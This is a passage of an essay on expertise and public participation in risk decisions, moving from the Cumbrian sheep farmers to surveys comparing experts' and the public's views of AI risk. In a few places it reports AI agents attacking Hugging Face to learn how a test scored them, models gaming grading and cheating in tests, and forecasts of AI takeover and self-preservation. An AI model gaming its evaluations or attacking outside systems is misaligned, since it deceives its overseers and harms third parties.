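Sociologists often cited the farmers and the AIDS activists as examples of "lay expertise". Collins and Evans thought the phrase contradictory, because a lay person is by definition not an expert. In their view, the Cumbrian farmers were experts without certificates. They were a small group of specialists with long experience of sheep on those hills, and their knowledge was as esoteric as a physicist's. Sociologists therefore can't draw conclusions about the general public from this case, since a London commuter would have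 known no more about hill sheep than the ministry did.

Collins and Evans accepted that sociologists had shown why officials and scientists should not make technical decisions alone. But those sociologists had not explained where participation should stop, which Collins and Evans called the problem of extension. It matters because governments usually have to act before scientists agree, so they need a way to decide whose technical advice to take.

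Their solution was to treat expertise as something real that people acquire through experience, rather than a title that society confers. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it. Those with interactional expertise can discuss the work competently with the people who do it, but could not do it themselves. Collins had acquired interactional expertise by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to tell which was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

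The distinction helps to explain what went wrong in Cumbria. The scientists and farmers each had contributory expertise, but neither group could discuss the other's field well enough to combine their knowledge. Only one group needs this ability, and Collins and Evans thought the scientists should have made the effort to acquire it. Failing that, the farmers needed a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself. The AIDS activists didn't need a go-between because they acquired interactional expertise themselves.

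Collins and Evans also separated expertise from the right to a say in decisions. Suppose London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have had an owner's rights over the sheep, but only the farmers would have known how to keep them alive. The owners could settle what they wanted by a vote, but not whether sheep thrive behind a fence.

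The theory also limits scientists' authority to their own specialisms. A chemist who has never worked on radioactive soil, however well qualified, has no more technical standing on the subject than any other citizen. People outside a specialism often feel surer of its findings than the specialists do, because they hear the conclusions without the arguments.

Sometimes the theory recommends less public involvement, because people can think they see the answer for themselves when they need an expert to interpret what they are seeing. This happened with two crash tests in 1984. In July, Britain's state electricity company crashed a train into a flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras. The flask survived, and the company's chairman said that people who were not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. Specialists noticed that there were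 no rails beyond the point of impact, where they might have pierced the flask, and that the wagon beneath it had no wheels to dig into the ground. In December, American agencies crashed an airliner carrying a new fuel designed to burn less fiercely. Viewers saw a huge fire and newspapers called the fuel a failure, but some experts found that much of it had not burned and that some passengers could have escaped.

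Collins and Evans listed cases in which they thought campaigners or much of the public had been wrong. In one, Greenpeace stopped the Brent Spar oil platform from being disposed of at sea and later admitted an error in its scientific assessment. In another, British parents were refusing the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of an alleged link with autism that hardly any scientists accepted.

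A much worse case occurred in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki resisted giving antiretroviral drugs to people with HIV and pointed out that some scientists considered them poisonous. In an essay reposted by AIDSTruth, Collins conceded that such scientists existed but called Mbeki "wrong for all practical purposes". Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths. A sociologist who shows only that experts disagree does not help a president decide what to do.

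The theory gives less guidance on which fields count. Experience alone does not qualify someone to advise a government, since even an astrologer can have a difficult skill that outsiders cannot imitate. Collins and Evans excluded astrology because it has no connection with what the relevant scientists do, but admitted they had little to say about how to make such choices. This gap is serious because outsiders with valuable knowledge may at first look like cranks.

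### Who chooses the question?

Wynne replied in the same journal in 2003 with *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, and the American scholar Sheila Jasanoff replied with *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*. After other critics accused him of romanticising the public, Wynne developed his answer in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008). He denied ever claiming that the public knows better than scientists, and agreed that trained scientists know more about the technical questions in their own fields. He objected that scientists and the government decide which questions to ask, and then treat anyone with a different question as ignorant of the answer.

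One of Wynne's examples was genetically modified crops. European regulators asked whether the crops were safe, but many people also wanted to know who would own the seeds, whether anyone needed them, and whether the companies would admit it if something unexpected happened. A scientist who treats all opposition as a mistaken belief about safety will respond with more safety data and, when that fails, may conclude that the public is even more confused than it seemed. Wynne thought this was why officials repeatedly announced that they had abandoned the deficit model, then brought it back in a new form.

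He argued that deciding what a public issue is about requires no special training, so every citizen is entitled to take part. Critics had taken him to be making the absurd claim that every citizen is qualified to calculate the chance of a reactor accident.

Jasanoff argued in *Technologies of Humility* (2003) that the choice of question can restrict the answer, as when regulators test chemicals one at a time, a practice Beck had also criticised. She also described a company that patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, which would have stopped farmers from replanting part of their harvest. When rumours spread that Monsanto would soon buy the company, a small activist group campaigned around the world and forced Monsanto to back down. Testing whether the crop was safe to eat would not have addressed the farmers' objection.

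She did not think public meetings alone would solve the problem. People may lack the time or knowledge to take part, or officials may invite them after making the important choices. Publishing all the data can make a dispute worse, because each side searches it for flaws in the other's case.

Jasanoff (2005) argues that experts who advise governments both report facts and make judgements on the public's behalf when the facts are inconclusive, and that they should have to answer to the public for those judgements. *Judgment Under Siege* compares how three countries try to make such judgements trustworthy. Americans emphasise sound science and professional standing. The British rely on individuals with good judgement and a record of public service, but a small group of them badly misjudged BSE. Germans build committees that represent every recognised interest, but once a committee is complete,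 nobody outside it has room to object.

Collins and Evans want citizens to settle questions of value through politics while experts settle technical ones. Wynne doubts that anyone can separate the two cleanly, because experts make value judgments in their technical work. The Cumbrian case supports him to some extent. Scientists asked when the caesium would fall below the limit, while the farmers asked how to keep a farm going until it did. The scientists also chose, without a public vote, to report average contamination over large areas. This left out differences between farms in the same valley, which mattered a great deal to the people who lived there.

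But Wynne's argument does not help a minister who has to decide tomorrow whether a vaccine causes autism. The answer does not depend on what parents value, and a public debate about the meaning of vaccination would not change it. In *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010) said their main concern was combating "technological populism". They accepted that the final decision is always political, but wanted it to follow as much open technical argument as was reasonable. In *Populism and science*, Collins and Evans compared independent experts to independent judges, who help restrain a government even when its voters dislike their decisions. Each side's advice seems right for a different stage. Citizens should help choose the questions, and most of them should then leave the technical ones to people with relevant experience, with or without degrees.

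### How fears grow and shrink

In 1988, Jeanne Kasperson, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and other researchers proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk, which tried to connect the psychology of risk with the behaviour of institutions. It starts with an event, such as a leak. Scientists, journalists, officials and campaign groups pass on information about the event, each selecting some details and adding an interpretation. People then respond to what they have heard, for instance by avoiding a product or demanding a new law. These responses cause harm of their own, which may spread to companies and places that had nothing to do with the leak.

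A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, became a standard illustration of how an analyst who counts only deaths can miss most of the economic damage. Scavengers took a capsule of caesium from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. Four people soon died and about 249 were contaminated, but some 112,000 queued to be checked. Buyers elsewhere in Brazil avoided farm produce from the whole state.

The framework also covers attenuation, in which people pay less attention to a hazard than its toll seems to justify. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, causes thousands of lung cancers a year in the United States, but it is natural, has no obvious culprit and never causes a dramatic accident.

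Several critics objected to the comparison with an amplifier. An engineer can compare a loudspeaker's sound with the original signal, but nobody has an undistorted risk to compare with the public's response. The anthropologist Steve Rayner made this point as soon as the framework appeared. In practice, analysts tend to use the experts' estimate as the original, which brings back the deficit model. Anyone who had applied the framework to Cumbria in July 1986 would probably have concluded that the farmers were amplifying a problem that experts expected to last three weeks.

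Other critics objected that the framework explains events only after they happen. If people panic, an analyst can say that society amplified the risk, and if they stay calm, that society attenuated it. The framework's defenders reply that it is a way of organising research, not a predictive theory. In one such study, of 128 hazardous events in the United States, Ortwin Renn, Slovic and their colleagues found, surprisingly, that public reactions depended more on how many people had been exposed than on how many were hurt. Those reactions may be sensible, since people who were exposed but unhurt have learned that they could be harmed.

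### Questions for judging a claim to expertise

These questions draw on Wynne's list of what the farmers looked for, Collins and Evans's emphasis on experience, and Jasanoff's concern with who chooses the question. People can ask them about a professor, a company or a campaigner without understanding the science in detail.

- What work has this person done on this technology, as opposed to a neighbouring subject?
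- Did the evidence come from conditions like the ones here, or from the equivalent of a different soil?
- How did the person's earlier predictions turn out, and did they admit the ones that failed?
- Have they consulted the people who use the technology or live beside it, and did they change anything as a result?
- What would they lose by reaching the opposite conclusion?
- Who chose the question, and does it leave out anyone who might be hurt?

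## What experts and the public say about the risks of AI

In Slovic's surveys, lay people ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities, while experts ranked it as less risky than bicycles. Experts are also much more hopeful than the public in surveys of general attitudes toward AI. The gap shrinks when researchers ask about particular harms, and experts are more worried than the public about large accidents.

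### Hopeful experts and a worried public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public and 15% of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

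Experts and the public were much closer on specific harms. Some 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Most people in both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. They disagreed more about work, with 64% of the public but 39% of experts expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs.

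O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found much the same pattern when they compared the views of 4,260 AI researchers with existing surveys of the British public. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the leading harms. They disagreed mainly about the benefits, since 36% of the public thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers.

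The results of such surveys also depend on the mix of men and women among the experts. In Pew's sample, 63% of the male experts but only 36% of the female experts expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%.

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. About 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic experts, most of them working in Germany, each rated fifteen of the statements, chosen at random. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public's ratings averaged 35 for risk and −5 for benefit, while the experts' averaged 19 for risk and 15 for benefit.

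The researchers then estimated how strongly those ratings were related to a person's overall opinion of AI. Perceived benefit mattered about equally to both groups (coefficients of 0.70 for the public and 0.62 for experts). The experts saw less risk in AI than the public did, and they also gave much less weight to the risk they saw (0.20, compared with 0.36).

The public thought it much more likely than the experts did that people would lose control of AI (18 against −24) or that AI would destroy humanity (−20 against −76). But the experts saw more risk than the public in criminals misusing AI, and in AI favouring certain groups or knowing everything about a person, which doesn't fit the view that lay people exaggerate every danger.

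Individual results from this survey need some caution. Each of the 119 experts rated only fifteen of the statements, so about 25 experts rated each one. More than half described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well-informed, rather than as experts. The risk scale is also hard to interpret. The experts gave the destruction of humanity a risk of 31, and AI that knows everything about them a risk of 74. Presumably they rated the first lower because they did not expect it to happen, in which case the scale mixes how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is.

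### Forecasts instead of attitudes

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids that problem by asking for probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's regular surveys of 339 experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people whose earlier predictions were unusually accurate.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a survey from May and June 2026 in which the public was less worried than experts and superforecasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

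One possible reason is that the public expects AI to improve more slowly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the previous wave, the median expert thought AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030, while the public's median was 2037. Someone who expects weaker systems has reason to expect fewer disasters and fewer benefits. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts but 42% of the public predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States. The public's figure is well above the 17% Pew found, perhaps because the institute's public panel consists largely of people who had taken part in earlier research and were unusually engaged.

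Experts who expect great benefits from AI may also see great risks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that AI progressed either slowly or rapidly up to 2030. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a newer wave of the survey, which asked about benefits. The experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. They did not expect people to be noticeably more satisfied with their lives in either case.

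That survey closed on 7 July 2026, four days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, so none of these surveys shows how experts or the public responded to the attack.

### How far experts disagree with one another

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists some well-known guesses at the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at 0%. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, put it at about 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, puts it at almost 100%. The figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and people who volunteer such numbers are not a random sample.

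Hinton and Christiano repeated their warnings in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

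The behaviour that worries Christiano is well documented, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how a test was scoring them. The three-year forecast is much harder to check and far from typical. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the institute's median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. The two predictions don't directly contradict each other, because a takeover need not kill anyone, but it is hard to believe that the median expert shares Christiano's alarm.

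*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind such disagreements. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers tended to fall into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other group saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

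Safety researchers' answers differed most from those of other professions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they rated the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI 1.3 on average, while academics rated it 2.9. But safety researchers made up only about 9% of those who stated their profession, and Field recruited most of them through one fellowship in Cambridge to which Field also belonged, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence.

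Field also asked about ideas that safety researchers use, including "instrumental convergence", the theory that agents with very different goals will want some of the same things, such as to avoid being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and those least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Field therefore suggested explaining the concepts better. This is the deficit model again, applied to machine learning experts instead of the public. Lack of knowledge may make some researchers complacent, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about the reasons to worry, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

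Profession mattered less in the larger panel, where Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Replacing some of the computer scientists on an advisory committee with economists would therefore probably not change its forecasts much, but choosing people from both sides of Field's divide probably would. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a discussion among 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

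### A 10% chance, 18 times over

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported much more alarming figures from a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or copying itself.

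If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap a good deal, so the combined chance would be lower, but it could not be below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The institute's panel was much less pessimistic about its 50-death event. Its experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by then.

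The difference has several possible causes. The Delphi study counted a loss of $100 billion, a million deaths and the collapse of democracy worldwide as equally catastrophic, so an expert thinking of a financial crash and one thinking of a pandemic could give the same answer. It also reported averages, which a few very high estimates can raise, while the institute reported medians. And when researchers divide a danger into parts, 24 in this case, people often give the parts a larger total than they would give the whole. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

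### Open and closed questions

O'Donovan and colleagues objected to asking for probabilities. In the summer of 2024, they emailed a survey to 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and about 5% completed it. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan's team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk made up 3.4% of answers.

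A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines announced researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Critics thought the survey was biased towards alarm. In October 2025, the polling company Roy Morgan asked 3,543 Australians a closed question about whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years, and a quarter believed that it does.

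| What researchers asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What one thing most worries you about AI? (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 3,718 AI researchers | 3.4% named existential risk |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction or something similar? (reported by Scientific American) | 2,778 AI researchers | 5% |
| Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? (Field) | 111 AI experts | 77% agreed |
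| Does AI present a risk of human extinction within twenty years? (Roy Morgan) | 3,543 Australians | 25% believed it does |

The same person could contribute to all of these results. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain to spread false information. She might name misinformation as her main worry, put the probability of extinction at 5%, agree that her colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe, and say that a risk of extinction exists. Open questions show which dangers come to mind first, while closed questions show what people think of a danger once it is mentioned.

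The 3.4% is also a narrow count, because separate categories covered the control of AI (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Adding these to the 3.4% gives 12%, or slightly less because some answers fell into more than one category. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus might be counted under malicious use instead. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people worried about controlling advanced AI than named extinction. Even so, most researchers who replied in 2024 were thinking mainly about what people would do with AI.

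Wording matters even more when people have to supply a number themselves. In one test, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different example probabilities. Answers that change this much with the wording do not reflect a settled opinion.

### Should AI be as safe as flying?

People with no settled opinion about the size of the risk may still know how much risk they would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel, a psychologist who also worked on the Delphi study, compared this standard with expert forecasts and concluded that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier.

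The article doesn't show the calculation behind this result, but readers can reconstruct it from the figures given. The chance of dying on a commercial flight is about one in 30 million. Across about 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year, that gives the 150 annual deaths Noetel cites. Multiplying by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, which matches Noetel's image of five large airliners crashing every day. Over the 75 years to 2100, the total is 45 million.

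Nobody expects AI to kill 600,000 people every year. The 45 million is an expected loss. Noetel's lowest expert estimate is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's eight billion people, 2% would give 16 million expected deaths and a gap of about 1,400. If it killed everyone, the gap would be about 14,000. A result near 4,000 needs a mixture of the two:

- a 0.4% chance that AI kills everyone gives 32 million expected deaths
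- a 1.6% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity gives about 13 million

Together these make 45 million. They are close to the median estimates of superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, which is probably where the 4,000 comes from. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of catastrophe at about 12%, including 3% for extinction. With those figures, the same calculation gives a gap of about 28,000, close to the 30,000 that Noetel attributes to AI experts.

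The estimate of 4,000 therefore depends mostly on the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction, which accounts for about 70% of the expected deaths. They gave that forecast before ChatGPT was released. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. That is a reason to take both groups seriously, but accuracy over three years is weak evidence that their forecasts for the next 75 years are right.

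How dangerous AI appears also depends on the safety standard used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the limits used in British nuclear regulation, where an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Among eight billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is an annual risk of about one in 13,000 per person. That estimate is 4,000 times too high by the aviation standard but just within the tolerable range for a nuclear plant. The specialists' estimate, about one in 1,900, is well outside that range. Neither comparison accounts for the fact that most of the expected deaths would come in a single event that left no survivors.

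It is also unclear how firmly Australians hold the aviation standard. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living twenty years longer, while the other half would accept it or were unsure. Yet even if such a catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, a 1% risk of it over 75 years would mean about 700 times as many expected deaths as aviation causes. People seem to demand more safety when the benefits aren't mentioned.

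In Noetel's survey, about 80% of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a fifty-year delay. These answers are better evidence that Australians want a slower and safer approach than the 4,000-fold gap is, because they don't depend on anyone's forecast being right. But this assumes that respondents believed a delay would work.

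### Who is an expert in what?

Most of these surveys define an expert as somebody who has published or presented work on AI. Collins and Evans would ask what that work qualifies the person to judge. People who train models know a good deal about how models go wrong, but predicting whether AI will take over the world also requires judging how companies, armies and governments would respond, which training models does not teach.

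Expertise in AI covers only part of what is needed to predict its effects on jobs. In Pew's survey, 62% of the conference speakers questioned as experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The experts probably know more about self-driving software. But drivers also secure loads, deal with customers and cope with breakdowns, and an economist or a union official may know more about how quickly haulage firms will replace them.

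People who test AI models have different experience from people who build them. METR's staff can compare models from several companies and have seen models cheat in tests, though they see only what developers allow. Insurers and safety regulators know how organisations behave when caution costs money. A hospital nurse knows which of an AI system's warnings her colleagues have stopped reading.

O'Donovan and colleagues think that closeness to a technology makes people less certain about it. Collins and Evans made the same point about scientific specialists, and sociologists summarise it as "distance lends enchantment". It may well be true of AI, but the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is not strong evidence for it. The four thousand researchers surveyed gave a wide variety of answers, which shows that they disagree, but each could still be confident in their own answer. Testing the idea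 would require asking people at several distances from the work how confident they are.

### Is there an AI counterpart to the Cumbrian farmers?

The hill farmers in Wynne's study had long experience of the land the scientists were making predictions about, and the scientists could have used that experience. Ordinary chatbot users are not much like them, because more than a billion people use AI and most know no more about it than other users do.

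Uber's test operators are a closer match, because they regularly encountered people crossing the road outside marked crossings, which the engineers' software did not allow for. Today's equivalent might be a translator who sees which errors a model makes in contracts, or a clerk who handles appeals when an automated system refuses someone a benefit. They have no credentials in AI, but they see failures that may never appear in a developer's tests.

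Hugging Face's staff, who told OpenAI about the attack, may be another example. Like the farmers, they knew about conditions in a place that the people making the predictions had not examined, although they were experts rather than lay people.

Outside testers such as METR are more like the go-between that Collins and Evans recommended for Cumbria than like the farmers. They can discuss technical matters with developers and carry information to and from them. But they spend little time where ordinary people use AI, so they can't pass on what the translator or the clerk knows without asking them.

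The comparison is limited because AI models change faster than sheep and hills do. A farmer's thirty years of experience remained useful in 1986, but some of what a translator has learned about one AI model will be wrong about its replacement a few months later.

Nobody, including its future developers, has local knowledge of a system that does not exist yet. Developers can study trends and experiment on existing models, but so far even good forecasters have had trouble keeping up with progress. In late April 2026, the institute's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. In early May, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

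People have local knowledge of the places that a future AI system would enter. An engineer at an electricity company may know which substation would fail first and which backup has not worked for years. This knowledge applies whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI agent. The engineer can often predict what an attack would do, though not how likely it is. Companies that write stories of possible disasters, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, could ask such people to check the stories.

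### Who gets asked

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, found that AI researchers tended to hold a deficit model of the public. They wanted people to take part "downstream", once a technology exists, rather than "upstream", when somebody is deciding what to build. In answer to the open question, about 200 researchers were most worried that the public misunderstood AI, while about four were most worried that nobody was asking the public what it wanted.

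The experts in the Delphi study judged that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, while developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing them. This division resembles Luhmann's distinction between those who decide and those who are affected. It strengthens the public's claim to a say in how much risk is acceptable, though it does not imply that the public should run safety tests.

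The public has so far had little say in how much AI risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer zero on consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers cannot set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI by themselves, and that no major jurisdiction has yet held the public deliberation needed to set one.

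Many AI organisations instead judge a model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to a baseline such as the models already available, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Each new model may add only a little risk while the total keeps rising. NASA's engineers similarly judged each damaged O-ring against the damage they had already accepted. A limit that the public had agreed in advance would not shift with each new model.

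Citizens' assemblies and juries are one way to set such a limit. The organisers choose ordinary people to reflect the wider population, give them several days to question specialists, and then ask for a decision. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer and colleagues describe two British juries, each with eighteen people, that spent five days comparing more accurate AI systems with ones that could better explain their decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for medical uses, but outside medicine they valued an explanation at least as much.

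An opinion poll that asked whether AI should explain itself would not have revealed that distinction. The juries also suggest a sensible division of work, since specialists told the jurors what each system could do and the jurors decided which qualities mattered. But their task was easier than judging catastrophic risk because they knew how accurate each system was. A jury on advanced AI would hear one respected specialist put the chance of disaster at zero and another put it at 50%. The jury could not settle that dispute, but it could decide how much evidence of safety a company should have to produce in the meantime.
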